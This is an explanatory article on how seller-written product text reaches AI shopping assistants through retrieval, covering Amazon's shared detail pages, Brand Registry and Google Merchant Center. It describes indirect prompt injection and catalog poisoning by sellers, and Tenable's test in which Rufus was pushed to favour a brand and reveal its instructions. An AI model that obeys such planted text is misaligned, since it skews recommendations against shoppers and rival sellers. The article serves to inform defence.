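# Seller-written text in the search indexes of AI shopping assistants: how it gets there and who can put it there

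## How a seller's text becomes part of what a shopping assistant reads

An AI shopping assistant is a chatbot that answers questions about products and suggests what to buy. Amazon runs one, Rufus, in its store, and search engines, general chatbots such as ChatGPT and the websites of individual shops offer others. The answers come from a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. That training text doesn't include a price that changed this morning or a kettle that went on sale after training ended. So when a shopper asks a question, the assistant looks up product records and passes their text to the model along with the question. A product record is the set of fields (title, description, price and so on) that describes one product in a catalog.

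Much of the text in those records comes from sellers, meaning any person or company that offers goods, whether on its own site or on someone else's marketplace. Shoppers are used to reading advertisements written by sellers, but with an assistant they read what the model makes of the seller's text. Amazon has reported that shoppers who use Rufus are over 60% more likely to complete a purchase. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, cite this figure as a sign of how far shopping has moved to such systems. It does not show that Rufus caused the purchases, since people who ask about a product may already be closer to buying it, but sellers still have reason to care which records the assistant picks.

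### Retrieval-augmented generation

Engineers call this kind of lookup retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) introduced the name and describes a system that combines two stores of knowledge. One is the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which hold the facts the model has absorbed. The other is an outside collection of documents that the system can search. A model working from its parameters alone was hard to update and could not show where an answer came from. The combined system achieved the best results of its time on three question-answering tasks and wrote more specific and more factual text than a comparable model without retrieval.

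The attraction for a shop is that staff can correct a price by editing a record, without retraining a model. But anyone who can edit the collection can also change part of what the model reads, and a large and mixed group of people can edit a product catalog.

### One kettle, from upload to answer

Suppose that a small company sells an electric kettle through a large online marketplace. The kettle and the marketplace are invented, and every number in the example is illustrative. The company fills in a form, or sends a product feed, which is a file or stream of product records that it keeps up to date. The finished record has these fields:

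| Field | Who writes it | Form | Words that reach the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Seller | Free text | 14 |
| Bullet points | Seller | Free text | 90 |
| Description | Seller, partly copied from the manufacturer's leaflet | Free text | 110 of 220 |
| Brand and category | Seller, choosing from fixed lists | Fixed choice | 3 |
| Price, capacity, power | Seller | Numbers | 6 |
| Barcode number | Seller, copying it from the box | Code | 0 |
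| Stock level | Seller | Number | 0 |
| Customer reviews | Customers | Free text | 40 |
| Average rating, delivery date | Marketplace | Number and date | 7 |

A free-text field accepts arbitrary sentences. The kettle has four of them, and the seller controls three.

In the first step, ingestion, the marketplace accepts the record, checks it, converts it to its own format and stores it. Then it splits long text into passages, because a search matches short passages more precisely and the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The 220-word description becomes two passages of 110 words, one on noise and materials, the other on cleaning and the warranty. Each passage keeps the record's number so that the software can rejoin them.

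Next the marketplace adds the passages to a retrieval index, the searchable store from which the assistant fetches product text. Two kinds of index are common. A word index, like the index at the back of a book, lists the passages that contain each word. A scoring rule such as BM25 then ranks the passages for a given question. Matching a rare word raises a passage's score more than matching a common one, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and length alone does not raise the score. An embedding index compares texts by meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a neural network computes from a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes a list for each passage in advance and one for the question when it arrives, then looks for the passages whose lists are closest to the question's.

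Suppose a shopper asks, "Which quiet kettle under £40 would suit a small kitchen?" The retriever, the component that makes the first selection, searches the index. One kettle costs £34, so it passes the price filter. Its bullet points say "low-noise boil" but never "quiet". A word index won't match that phrase to "quiet", but an embedding index probably will. The seller can improve the kettle's chances in a word index by adding "quiet" to the listing, without anyone considering it an attack.

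A reranker then compares each candidate more closely with the question, reorders the candidates, and passes on the best matches. In Yin and colleagues' test system, the retriever passed on ten products, the reranker kept the best five, and the generator, the language model that writes the answer, had to recommend three. They represented each product only by its title and bullet points, so the search relied entirely on listing text. The same language model served as both reranker and generator. In such a system, the seller's text reaches a language model twice, and at the reranking stage it helps determine which competing products reach the generator.

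A record that drops out at any stage cannot appear in the answer, so editing its text can hurt the seller as well as help. Yin and colleagues found that many hostile edits made the record drop out at the first search.

The last step before the answer is to combine all the text that the generator gets for that answer, which is called the context. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes a production system that puts the developer's instructions first, then the conversation so far, then descriptions of the tools that the model may use, and adds the results of each lookup as more text. Software splits the context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model receives them as a single sequence.

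For the kettle question, suppose that the developer's instructions and tool descriptions run to 400 words, that there is no earlier conversation, and that five records go in, each as long as the kettle's. The shopper's question has 10 words. The context then has this make-up:

| Part of the context | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Free text from five sellers | 1,070 | 61% |
| Developer's instructions | 400 | 23% |
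| Customer reviews | 200 | 11% |
| Prices, ratings and other short fields | 80 | 5% |
| Shopper's question | 10 | under 1% |

Sellers supply about 107 words for every word of the shopper's question. The kettle's seller alone supplies 214 words, more than a tenth of everything the model reads. A real assistant may have longer instructions or leave out the descriptions, which would change these shares, but the question would still be short.

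The generator may then recommend "a quiet 1.7-litre kettle that suits small kitchens". The seller supplied the claim about noise, but the assistant states it in the same voice as everything else. Unless the assistant marks the source of each statement, the shopper cannot tell that this claim came from the seller and that the marketplace computed the average rating.

### Data and instructions in one sequence

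The developer's 400 words are meant to instruct the model to recommend three products, keep to the budget and not invent features. The 1,070 words from sellers are meant as material for the answer. Developers think of the instructions and the seller records as separate, and often store them in separate variables, but the model processes both as tokens in one sequence.

An older problem in computer security helps show what is missing. Many websites keep their data in databases and query them in a language called SQL. In the early days, programmers often built a query by inserting a visitor's input directly into a command, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL into a name field could make the database run it. Parameterised queries solved this problem. The programmer fixes the command in advance and leaves a marked slot for the input, and the database engine treats anything in that slot as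 a value, even if it contains SQL.

Language models have no separate slot for text that should be treated only as data. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The model computes a likely continuation from all the text before it. A sentence in a kettle description affects that computation in the same way as a sentence in the developer's instructions. Whether the model follows the sentence depends on patterns from training, not on an enforced rule.

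Developers try to make models separate instructions from data. They train models to rank the developer's instructions above anything in retrieved text, mark the retrieved text with special delimiters, or run a separate program that looks for attacks. David C grants that such measures make an attack harder, but objects that each imposes the distinction on a technology that does not itself make it. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever close this gap as completely as parameterised queries closed the one behind SQL injection. His view fits the record so far, in which successive defences have lowered the success rate of attacks without bringing it to zero.

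Indirect prompt injection exploits this gap. An attacker places text in material that a model will read as data, and writes it so that the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the assistant, only a way to write into something it will retrieve. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues planted instructions in content that a system would fetch on someone else's behalf, and tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on applications they built themselves. Text on a web page that was invisible to human visitors changed what the Bing sidebar did when its user had that page open.

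Their list of possible harms includes data theft and fraud, but those closest to shopping are milder. A model influenced this way could summarise documents wrongly, hide particular sources or advertise without disclosing it. They also saw models run follow-up searches for evidence supporting the planted text, and worried that users would accept the result because the model wrote in a confident and apparently impartial tone. These demonstrations show what was possible on early 2023 systems, but they don't measure how often such attacks would succeed against a current assistant.

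OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a ranking of the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models, and the August 2026 edition again puts prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on the number of recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop injections, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried, and incident records don't show which explanation is correct. When a seller uses prompt injection to rank higher, the attack may also work without anyone noticing, because a slightly skewed recommendation does not look like an incident.

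Whichever explanation is correct, OWASP advises developers to assume that the boundary around the instructions will eventually fail, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go.

### What ordinary input checks can do

Every marketplace checks incoming records, but those checks may not solve the problem. For the kettle, the software confirms that the title has fewer than 200 characters, the text is in a valid encoding (the scheme that turns characters into bytes), no required field is empty and the price is a positive number.

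Format checks work well on the price field because the software can specify exactly what an acceptable price looks like, and no instruction to a language model fits that specification. The same is true of a category chosen from a fixed list. But the description field accepts any text up to 2,000 characters, so a sentence aimed at a model passes the length check, along with the checks that the text is validly encoded and the required field is filled. These checks test the form of the text and miss the effect its meaning has on a model.

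David C warns against relying on a stricter rule that bans certain phrases, since an attack can be reworded in endless ways to avoid any list. A ban on all commands would also fail, because honest listings are full of them. A kettle's description, for example, should include "Fill to the minimum line before switching on." That command is meant for the person using the kettle, and a filter has to determine that from the meaning, as a human reader would.

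Encoding checks are still useful because they can strip characters that are present in the text but invisible on the page, which removes one way of hiding a sentence from the staff who review listings. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint publication by six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, recommends validation and injection filters, and says strong controls of this sort can "partially mitigate" many common risks. It also recommends that the system weigh how far to trust each source of data. A catalog could supply that information if it records who wrote each field, but merging all the fields into one block of text before indexing loses it.

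### False claims, persuasion and instructions

Besides the honest text and the text aimed at the model in this example, a catalog contains other content that an operator would rather keep out of an answer, and a check that catches one kind may not catch another.

The seller's false claim is that the kettle boils a full 1.7 litres in 60 seconds. The same record gives the power as 3,000 watts, and heating that much water from 20°C to boiling takes about 570 kilojoules, so even with no heat lost the kettle needs roughly 190 seconds. The model may still repeat the claim, because its developer asked it to answer from the record. A filter that looks for instructions would not catch the claim, because it contains none. NVIDIA, the chip maker, describes the same mechanism with a medical example, in which someone inserts invented side effects or dangerous dosages into the documents an assistant searches,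 and the assistant passes them on. *AI Insights*, a piece of UK government guidance, likewise lists "RAG poisoning", the introduction of malicious data into a model's sources, separately from prompt injection. Catching a false claim requires comparing it with something outside the sentence, such as a laboratory report, the manufacturer's data sheet or, as here, the laws of physics and the power rating in the same record.

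Generative engine optimisation means editing content so that AI systems are more likely to find it, use it or recommend it. A kettle seller, for example, might add "quiet" next to "low-noise", name small kitchens as the ideal setting, and rewrite the bullet points to answer questions that shoppers often ask. Much of this helps shoppers, who do want to know whether a kettle is quiet. It becomes a problem when a product is chosen for its wording and would not have been chosen on its merits. Checking facts would do little to prevent this, since persuasive text can be entirely true. The agencies' guidance reports a similar problem with models that choose among software tools by reading their descriptions, which pick the persuasively worded ones more often. The agencies recommend a standard format for these descriptions, free of persuasive language. A marketplace could do something similar for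 kettles by listing noise in decibels in a number field.

An instruction aimed at the model differs from both because it addresses the assistant rather than the shopper. It doesn't have to make any claim about the kettle, true or false, and it contains nothing to persuade a shopper. A seller would use it to move its own product up the ranking or a rival's down, and the shopper may still end up with a good kettle. Rijo reports that researchers who tested web shopping agents in 2026 saw agents make acceptable recommendations that disadvantaged a competing seller. Shoppers in such cases have no reason to complain, so complaints are not a reliable way to detect these instructions. An operator has to look for text that addresses the assistant, or build the system so that such text has little effect when it gets through.

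These kinds of text can overlap. Yin and colleagues separate legitimate rewriting of content from prompt injection, yet the injections they include cover methods in which a second language model repeatedly revises the added text based on the target system's output. The result may read much like sales copy. A single paragraph can also do all three things at once. The distinction is still useful to anyone who runs a catalog, because a marketplace that has tested every kettle in a laboratory may have no defence against instructions, and even a very good injection filter will miss the claim of a 60-second boil.

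### Who can write, what is checked, and how soon it counts

How exposed an assistant is to seller-written text depends heavily on the catalog behind it. For every catalog, feed and web crawl, it matters who can write each field, what (if anything) is checked and when, and how soon an edit goes live.

The seller writes the kettle's title, bullet points and description, but copied part of the description from the manufacturer. Customers write the reviews. An employee with the account password can change any of the seller's fields, and so can an outside program the seller has given access to. The account name alone therefore isn't enough to identify who wrote the text.

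When a marketplace checks a seller's text matters as much as what it checks for. Suppose the marketplace looks closely at new listings but only lightly at later edits. A seller could then submit a plain description, wait for approval and change it the following week. If the index also takes in edits every hour, while a human reviewer looks at a sample of changed records each night, an edit made in the early morning could affect the assistant's answers for most of a day before anyone had a chance to see it.

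The delay also applies to deletions. When the marketplace deletes a bad sentence from the kettle's page, the assistant keeps retrieving the old passage until the index next updates. A shopper who follows the recommendation in the meantime will find a page that no longer contains the text it was based on.

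## Amazon: a product page that many sellers can edit

On Amazon, several companies can write the same product record, unlike in the kettle example, where one company wrote most of it. This is because Amazon keeps one page per product, no matter how many companies sell it. A shopper who opens a kettle's page sees one title, one set of bullet points and one description, even if a dozen sellers compete there on price.

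### How Amazon chooses the text

Amazon gives each product a catalog number, the ASIN, and a product detail page. A seller first searches the catalog for its product. If the product already has a page, the seller adds an offer to it, and otherwise Amazon creates a new page. Amazon's *Get to Know the Product Detail Page*, a help page for US sellers, calls the detail page "a shared space". Anyone who lists an offer may submit a title, description, images, bullet points and variations, such as different sizes or colours. Some categories have extra fields, such as optical zoom for cameras. A seller has sole control only over the price, condition and shipping options of its own offer, so nearly all the free text is in fields that sellers share.

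Amazon displays only some of what sellers submit. Sarah B's *Feed*, a help article from the feed-software company GoDataFeed, reproduces Amazon's explanation of how it chooses. Software picks among the available titles, features and descriptions by comparing the contributing sellers' standing, which Amazon calls Detail Page Control. That standing depends partly on sales volume, refund rate, buyer feedback and claims under the A-to-z Guarantee, Amazon's refund scheme for orders that go wrong. Amazon itself can be the winning contributor, and its staff don't adjust the rankings by hand. The article is undated, but Amazon's rules of March 2025 list the same factors for contributors to registered brands.

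These factors measure how well a company sells and serves its customers, and are little evidence that its text is accurate. They make an attack harder from a new account, which would probably lose to established sellers because it has no sales, but they don't hinder an attacker who is already an established seller. Because the software draws on several contributions, a page may also combine one seller's title with another's description, and readers can't tell who wrote which part.

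### What Brand Registry changes

Brand Registry is Amazon's programme for companies that own a brand. Once a brand is enrolled, other sellers lose most of their control over the text. In *Restricted edit permissions*, a post on Amazon's UK seller forum, Seller_H9zYMGnbc0ksb quoted the message telling such sellers that they may create an offer for the product but may not change any other attribute or request a change. The poster claimed to be the brand's registered owner, so the restriction may also lock out the brand owners it is meant to protect.

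An Amazon moderator described a slightly less strict rule to Seller_vN7xtIlKICeTn, whose edits to a listing were not appearing. The moderator wrote that changes to a branded item's page need the brand owner's approval, but other sellers can suggest them. According to Amazon's *Quick Tip*, the evidence for a suggestion must include a sharp photograph of the item in its original packaging, with both the barcode and the disputed attribute visible. Such a photograph would settle a dispute about the kettle's wattage. The requirement would also block most text written for a language model, because manufacturers are unlikely to have printed such text on the packaging.

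Accounts that the brand has authorised do not routinely face this test. The brand's administrator gives each of them a selling role. Under the March 2025 version of Amazon's *Product detail page rules*, accounts with the same role have equal weight, but if two authorised accounts submit different text for one field, the automatic system may choose between them by sales volume, refund rate, feedback and claims. Accounts with the same role are therefore not guaranteed an equal chance of having their text appear on the page.

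Amazon will not mediate between authorised accounts or disclose the name, seller ID, email address or other identity of the contributor whose text is displayed. Its support staff cannot edit an authorised account's contribution to a registered brand's page, and a company that finds an error there has to file an abuse report.

### A brand owner, a reseller and a stolen account

In this invented example, Northmoor makes the kettle and sells 60 a month on Amazon. Hartley, a reseller, buys the same kettle from a wholesaler and sells 900 a month with few refunds. Brightwell is Northmoor's official distributor.

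Before Northmoor joins Brand Registry, Hartley submits a new description, copied by mistake from the leaflet for an older model. Hartley has the stronger sales record, so Amazon's software displays Hartley's text. The page now gives the wrong capacity, and an assistant that reads it may repeat the error to every shopper who asks, including those who buy from Northmoor.

Northmoor then registers the brand and gives Brightwell's account the same selling role as its own. Hartley can still sell the kettle but can no longer rewrite the page. A month later, a thief gets Brightwell's password and adds a sentence aimed at the shopping assistant to the bullet points. The contribution comes from an authorised account with a good sales record, and the ranking factors do not distinguish the thief from Brightwell's staff.

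| Account | Before registration | After registration |
|---|---|---|
| Northmoor, the brand owner | Competes with every other seller's text | Contributes through its selling role and controls the roles of others |
| Hartley, a reseller with no role | Competes, and often wins through its sales | Adds an offer, and may suggest changes with proof |
| Brightwell, used by a thief | Competes on Brightwell's record | Has equal weight with any account in the same role |

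When Northmoor spots the sentence, Amazon won't tell it which account is responsible. Northmoor's administrator can check which accounts have a role, ask Brightwell about the sentence, and remove Brightwell's role. That may take one phone call when there are two accounts, but a brand with forty distributors in several countries could need days, and the sentence may stay on the page in the meantime. The worst case is that someone steals the administrator's account, because only administrators can change roles.

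In *How to Report Incorrect Brand Name Changes*, Amazon acknowledges sellers' complaints that others have changed brand names without permission, and asks sellers to report these changes as abuse. In June 2026, a seller commenting on another Amazon announcement wrote that hijackers had taken over its listings and changed the brands, and that Amazon was blocking its attempts to correct them. Neither post shows how often this happens, or whether the people making the changes used stolen accounts or their own.

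For about two months in 2026, brand owners could see such changes more easily. On 16 February, according to Dougal_Amazon in *Engage With Amazon*, Amazon launched a tool called Review Listing Changes for sellers with the Brand Representative role. *Review Listing Changes Tool*, by Michelle_Amazon, describes a dashboard of material changes to a brand's products over the previous 60 days, including products listed by other sellers. From 20 April, Amazon limited the dashboard to upcoming changes suggested by its own AI, and said it was working on a better way to show recent changes. So Northmoor might have found the thief's edit there in March, but probably wouldn't have found it in May.

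### What the listing rules cover

Amazon's rules for detail pages mostly concern honesty, tidiness and keeping customers in the store. They apply whether or not a brand is registered.

| Rule | What it keeps out | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| No HTML, JavaScript or other code, except line breaks in descriptions | Scripts and text hidden by page styling | Any sentence in ordinary words |
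| No web addresses, email addresses or phone numbers | Attempts to take the sale elsewhere | Attempts to influence an assistant inside the store |
| No reviews, quotes or testimonials | Seller-written praise presented as a customer's | The seller's own praise, if it avoids banned promotional wording |
| No price, availability or condition in shared text | Details that differ between offers | Claims about quality and use |
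| Accurate and clearly written text | False or confusing claims, if Amazon detects them | False claims that nobody checks |

The ban on code makes it much harder to hide text. Greshake and colleagues could make an instruction invisible to people visiting their test web page, but this field accepts only plain text and line breaks. A sentence on an Amazon page has to be visible to shoppers, although few may read a long description to the end.

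Until mid-2026, Amazon allowed product titles of up to 200 characters. Amazon's *Updates to improve your product titles begin on July 27* (2026) announced a limit of 75 for everything except media, and a new searchable field, Item Highlights, that holds another 125. My Amazon Guy's *The Amazon 75-Character Title Limit Starts July 27* adds that stores in Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates are exempt. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon's New Product Title Policy Also Applies to Its Own Listings* reports that Amazon later moved the start to 3 August, and that sellers had by then updated over 984 million titles. Sellers still have 200 characters of short searchable text across the two fields, and can put longer text in bullet points and descriptions.

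A version of Amazon's *Product title requirements and guidelines* from before the shorter limit also restricts titles to standard letters and numbers and bans subjective phrases such as "Best seller". Some rules for other text ban particular phrases too. One seller who replied to a notice from Amazon asked why listings could not include "made from bamboo" when an approved example contained "made from 100% cotton". Software can easily enforce a list of banned phrases, but David C's objection still applies, because a sentence aimed at a model can be worded in any way.

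The March 2025 rules have no clause on text addressed to AI systems, but Amazon could still remove such text under more general rules. Descriptions must help customers understand the product, and sellers may edit a page only to better describe the product as originally listed. An instruction to an assistant does neither. Amazon's *Ensure your listings meet detail page guidelines* says the company may remove individual bullet points or parts of a description that break its policies, but a person or program has to notice the text first.

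Some evidence suggests that Amazon automatically checks edits when sellers make them. In June 2026, a seller trying the new title tools reported that Amazon's system flagged the first bullet point for false or promotional claims or external links, whatever the seller typed there. This suggests that the system checks bullet points for meaning as well as length, and that it was making mistakes at the time. One report is not enough to judge how well the system would recognise text meant for an assistant.

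The rules also cover sellers who wait for approval and then change the text. Amazon forbids sellers to repeatedly add and remove prohibited content to avoid its controls, and may end their selling privileges if they do. A single edit made after approval and left in place doesn't fit that description, so it would be a violation only if it broke another rule.

### What seller identity checks establish

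Two laws require marketplaces to know who their sellers are. The INFORM Consumers Act, in force in the United States since June 2023, requires marketplaces to collect and verify the bank details, tax numbers and contact information of high-volume sellers. These are sellers with at least 200 sales of new goods and $5,000 in revenue within twelve months. Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires an online marketplace to obtain a trader's name and contact details, an identity document or electronic equivalent, payment account details and any trade register number before the trader can sell to consumers in the EU. The marketplace must also make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable and complete.

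These checks make it easier to find a company that sells dangerous or counterfeit goods, and they discourage people who would otherwise open a new account after each ban. They verify the trader but don't cover the kettle's description. The part of Article 30 closest to the content of a listing requires traders to certify that they will offer only products or services that comply with EU law, but this promise concerns the goods rather than the text describing them.

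A verified identity also doesn't prove who typed a sentence. In the kettle example, Brightwell would pass both checks even though a thief was using its account. Hartley would pass too, even though its description was copied from the wrong leaflet.

### Amazon's software as an author

Amazon now writes some of the text on these pages. According to Amazon's *Product listings with gen AI*, its listing tool can generate a title, bullet points and description from a few words, an image or the URL of a page on the seller's website. Amazon says more than 900,000 sellers have used its AI listing tools and that they accept the text with little or no editing about 90% of the time. Sellers must agree that they have reviewed the text and that it is accurate, but since they edit so little, many probably read it only briefly.

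Amazon also proposes changes to existing listings. Its Review Listing Changes tool uses generative AI, Amazon's catalog and the brand's website to suggest corrections and fill in missing entries. It leaves out prices, ordering details and legally sensitive attributes. According to Amazon's *Use new dashboard to view changes to your brand's product detail pages*, the tool makes suggestions where Amazon detects content that may be wrong or against policy. Amazon publishes each change unless the brand owner objects within 14 days. One seller wrote on the forum in summer 2026 that the link to the tool had stopped working a few weeks before the new title rules took effect.

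Amazon applies the same 14-day review to titles that are too long. Its AI writes a shorter title and moves the remaining details to Item Highlights, and if the owner does nothing, the new version replaces the old one. According to Zentail, a company that sells listing software, Amazon has told sellers that they remain responsible for a violation even if Amazon's AI causes it.

Automatic rewriting might reduce the risk from hostile text or add to it. A model that shortens a title may drop a sentence that has nothing to do with the product. But the model also reads text from sellers and websites, so a planted instruction could affect it just as it could affect the shopping assistant. The result would then appear on the page as Amazon's own suggestion. Amazon reports no such case in its descriptions of these tools, and the risk is only an inference from how they work.

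### What the assistant reads

Amazon launched its shopping assistant as Rufus in 2024 and renamed it Alexa for Shopping on 13 May 2026, according to Amazon's page about the assistant. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported that shoppers had to click an icon to open Rufus, whereas the new assistant answers by default in Amazon's main search bar when a query calls for it. In its launch announcement, Amazon also described AI overviews at the top of search results and on product pages. Seller-written text can therefore influence the AI answers shown to shoppers who did not choose to open a chatbot. *Amazon Launches Alexa for Shopping in Canada* (Blake, 2026) reported that the assistant arrived there in November 2026, free and without requiring a Prime membership.

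Amazon says the assistant draws on the product catalog, customer reviews, community questions and answers, and information from the web. For questions about products and trends, it uses retrieval-augmented generation to draw on publications such as *The New York Times* and *Good Housekeeping*. In an earlier post about Rufus, Amazon wrote that answers about a product came from "product listing details", reviews and community answers. Listing details include seller-written text, but Amazon's phrase doesn't specify which fields.

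| Material | Who supplies it | Is it an input to the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Listing details, as a group | Sellers, brand owners and Amazon | Confirmed by Amazon |
| Customer reviews | Customers | Confirmed by Amazon |
| Community questions and answers | Customers, sellers and manufacturers | Confirmed by Amazon |
| Web content, including named publications | Outside publishers | Confirmed by Amazon |
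| Stock and delivery estimates | Sellers and Amazon | Stated by an Amazon executive |
| Title, bullet points, description | Sellers, brand owners and Amazon | Very likely, but not named individually |
| Item Highlights | Sellers, brand owners and Amazon | Confirmed for search, assumed for the assistant |
| A+ Content, the illustrated section that brands can add | Brand owners | Assumed |

The assistant's index very probably includes titles, bullet points and descriptions, since they make up most of a listing. It is less certain that it includes Item Highlights, a new field. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes an Amazon FAQ in which Item Highlights and the title count equally as inputs for search, but the assistant may not use the same fields as the search engine. Advice to sellers often overlooks this distinction. *How Do Amazon Sellers Optimize Listings for AI Shopping Assistants?*,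 from the marketing consultancy Netpeak, recommends comparison charts in A+ Content because the assistant can compare products side by side, but that ability doesn't show that it reads the charts.

The claim that the assistant has stock and delivery data comes from an interview remark that Shopifreaks' *Amazon sunsets Rufus chatbot and launches Alexa for Shopping* (2026) reports second-hand. Daniel Rausch, Amazon's top Alexa executive, argued that the assistant beats rivals from OpenAI and Google because it has direct access to reviews, the catalog, stock and delivery estimates and doesn't have to scrape web results. Direct access makes a delivery date more reliable, but it doesn't make a seller's description more accurate than the same description on the seller's website.

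In its launch post for Rufus, Amazon instead described the assistant as "trained on" the catalog, reviews, community answers and web information. If Amazon meant this literally, seller text could reach the assistant through training as well as retrieval. Retrieved text stops mattering once Amazon removes it from the page and the index, but text used in training may have some effect on the model until Amazon retrains or replaces it. One edited bullet point among many millions of listings would probably have little effect on the model through training, so retrieval is the more practical concern.

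More than one model may read a seller's text. AWS News' *How Rufus scales conversational shopping experiences to millions of Amazon customers* (2025) summarises a post by the Rufus team about moving from a single custom model to several models on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running them. A router sends different kinds of question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's Nova models or a custom model built on store knowledge. A sentence in a listing might therefore affect answers to one kind of question but not another, which would make an attack harder to plan and harder for Amazon to test for.

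The assistant can now also show products from other online stores through Shop Direct. PPC Land reports that Amazon began accepting outside product feeds for Shop Direct in March 2026, when about 400,000 merchants were taking part and offered over 100 million products in total. A feature called Buy for Me can buy some of these products with the customer's stored card. In its accounts of the assistant, Amazon does not say how long an edit to a product record takes to first appear in an answer.

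### Reviews that sellers arrange but do not write

Customers write reviews, and Amazon bars sellers from putting reviews or testimonials in listing text, but a company can still change what the reviews appear to show without writing any. Community answers are less clearly separate from the seller, because Amazon has let sellers and manufacturers answer questions alongside buyers.

In a February 2023 complaint against The Bountiful Company, a maker of vitamins and supplements, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described how products on Amazon can share ratings and reviews. Products that Amazon treats as variations share a detail page, which shows their combined number of ratings, average score and reviews. They also share badges such as "#1 Best Seller". According to the complaint, Bountiful asked Amazon in 2020 and 2021 to group new supplements with established ones that had different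 formulas. Bountiful made these requests as a vendor that sold its goods to Amazon, not as a marketplace seller.

Bountiful had Amazon combine two of the new products, from a range called Stress Comfort, with three established products. According to an internal email, people did not love the new products, but sales "spiked the second we variated the pages". The company wanted to give slow-selling products a boost in ratings and reviews and let them borrow other products' badges, according to another message.

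Suppose a new supplement has 12 ratings averaging 3.1 stars and joins a page with 4,000 ratings averaging 4.6. The combined average is (12 × 3.1 + 4,000 × 4.6) ÷ 4,012, or just under 4.6. The new product's poor scores have almost no effect, so its shoppers see essentially the old product's rating.

The FTC called this review hijacking, and the case was its first against the practice. On 28 March 2023, it approved a final order requiring Bountiful to pay $600,000 and stop using such tactics. A year later, it announced that it was sending more than $527,000 to consumers.

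The case predates Rufus, but the method would also work on an assistant that summarises reviews. Asked whether customers find the new supplement helpful, the assistant could give an enthusiastic answer based on genuine reviews of a different product. Filters for instructions or fake reviews would not catch this. To avoid the error, the assistant would need to know which version each reviewer had bought and leave out reviews of other versions. Amazon's rules require variations to relate properly to the main product and forbid sellers from reusing a listing for a new version. But anyone with an offer on a shared page can still propose how its variations are grouped.

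### Tenable's test of Rufus

Tenable's *Amazon Rufus AI* reports that researchers at the security company got Rufus to recommend Pepsi as a healthier alternative to Coca-Cola. They also got it to reveal its developer's instructions and to answer questions it should have refused, including how a teenager could buy alcohol. Tenable reported the weakness to Amazon in August 2024. Amazon replied that it had already found the problem itself, which was still unfixed when Tenable published.

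Tenable's test did not involve seller-written text. Tenable mentions both direct and indirect prompt injection and argues that someone could misuse reviews and product descriptions for this purpose, but says it did not tamper with the data that Rufus retrieves. Doing so could have harmed real users and would have broken Amazon's user agreement. The test therefore shows that Rufus could be pushed into favouring a brand, but not whether a sentence in a listing could have done it. The same legal and ethical limits apply to other outside researchers, who have used their own systems to experiment with Amazon product data and planted reviews.

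## Google Merchant Center: answers and manuals that merchants supply for AI Mode

Shops send product data to Google through Google Merchant Center. The account holder, called the merchant, submits its own record for each product, so ten shops that sell the same kettle send ten records. A reseller can't overwrite the manufacturer's description here, although Hartley did so on Amazon. But a merchant can now put far more text in its record, and several other parties may be able to write to that record on its behalf.

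### How records enter Merchant Center

Merchants submit the main record in a primary feed, which may be a text file, an XML file or data sent through the Merchant API. Google's *Product data specification* requires a title of up to 150 characters and a description of up to 5,000. Both must match the landing page, the page on the shop's website that a shopper reaches from the listing.

A merchant can add a supplemental feed, which holds extra fields for products already in the primary feed. Google joins the two by product ID, and extra data with the wrong ID has no effect, according to Productsup's *Google Conversational Attributes*, the manual for a tool that prepares feeds. To use supplemental feeds, the merchant has to turn on an add-on, which according to Google also provides attribute rules. These rules change values inside Merchant Center after a file has arrived. Google's *Set up custom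 attributes to use in attribute rules* describes using them to fill in or modify other fields. The stored text can therefore differ from every file the merchant sent, so anyone tracing a suspicious sentence has to check the rules as well.

Suppose Northmoor, the invented kettle maker, also sells from its own website. Its staff send a primary feed with the title, description and price, while an agency maintains a supplemental file with twelve questions and answers about the kettle. Google combines them into one record, so neither Northmoor's staff nor the agency can see the whole record in its own file.

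### Where Google uses the text

*New tech and tools for retailers to succeed* (Srinivasan, 2026) announced dozens of new fields for AI Mode, Gemini and Business Agent. AI Mode lets people converse with a language model in Google Search, and Gemini is Google's general chatbot. In May, Google opened these "conversational attributes" to retailers worldwide (*How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features*, 2026).

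The May announcement also introduced a report that compares a brand's share of voice, roughly its prominence in AI answers, with that of similar brands. According to Google's *Insights for AI-powered shopping experiences coming soon* (2026), the report covers AI Mode, the Gemini app and the AI Overviews in search results. A merchant could rewrite its answers and see whether its share of voice rises. This would help with honest generative engine optimisation, but a merchant could also test manipulative text this way.

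Business Agent is a chatbot that answers questions about one brand when a shopper looks the brand up on Google. Google's *Get started with Business Agent* explains that Gemini models analyse information from the merchant's account and website. Eligible merchants can choose the agent's colours, welcome message and tone. Until they do, shoppers see a standard version with Google's branding, so Google may use a merchant's text before anyone at the company has configured the agent.

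A rival has no obvious way to get its record into an agent that answers from one merchant's data. The greater risk is that the agent will repeat a mistake or an outsider's sentence in the brand's voice. If the company is a marketplace, its agent may still depend on text from many people. Individual sellers write the listings on Poshmark, for example, which is one of the first retailers that Srinivasan names.

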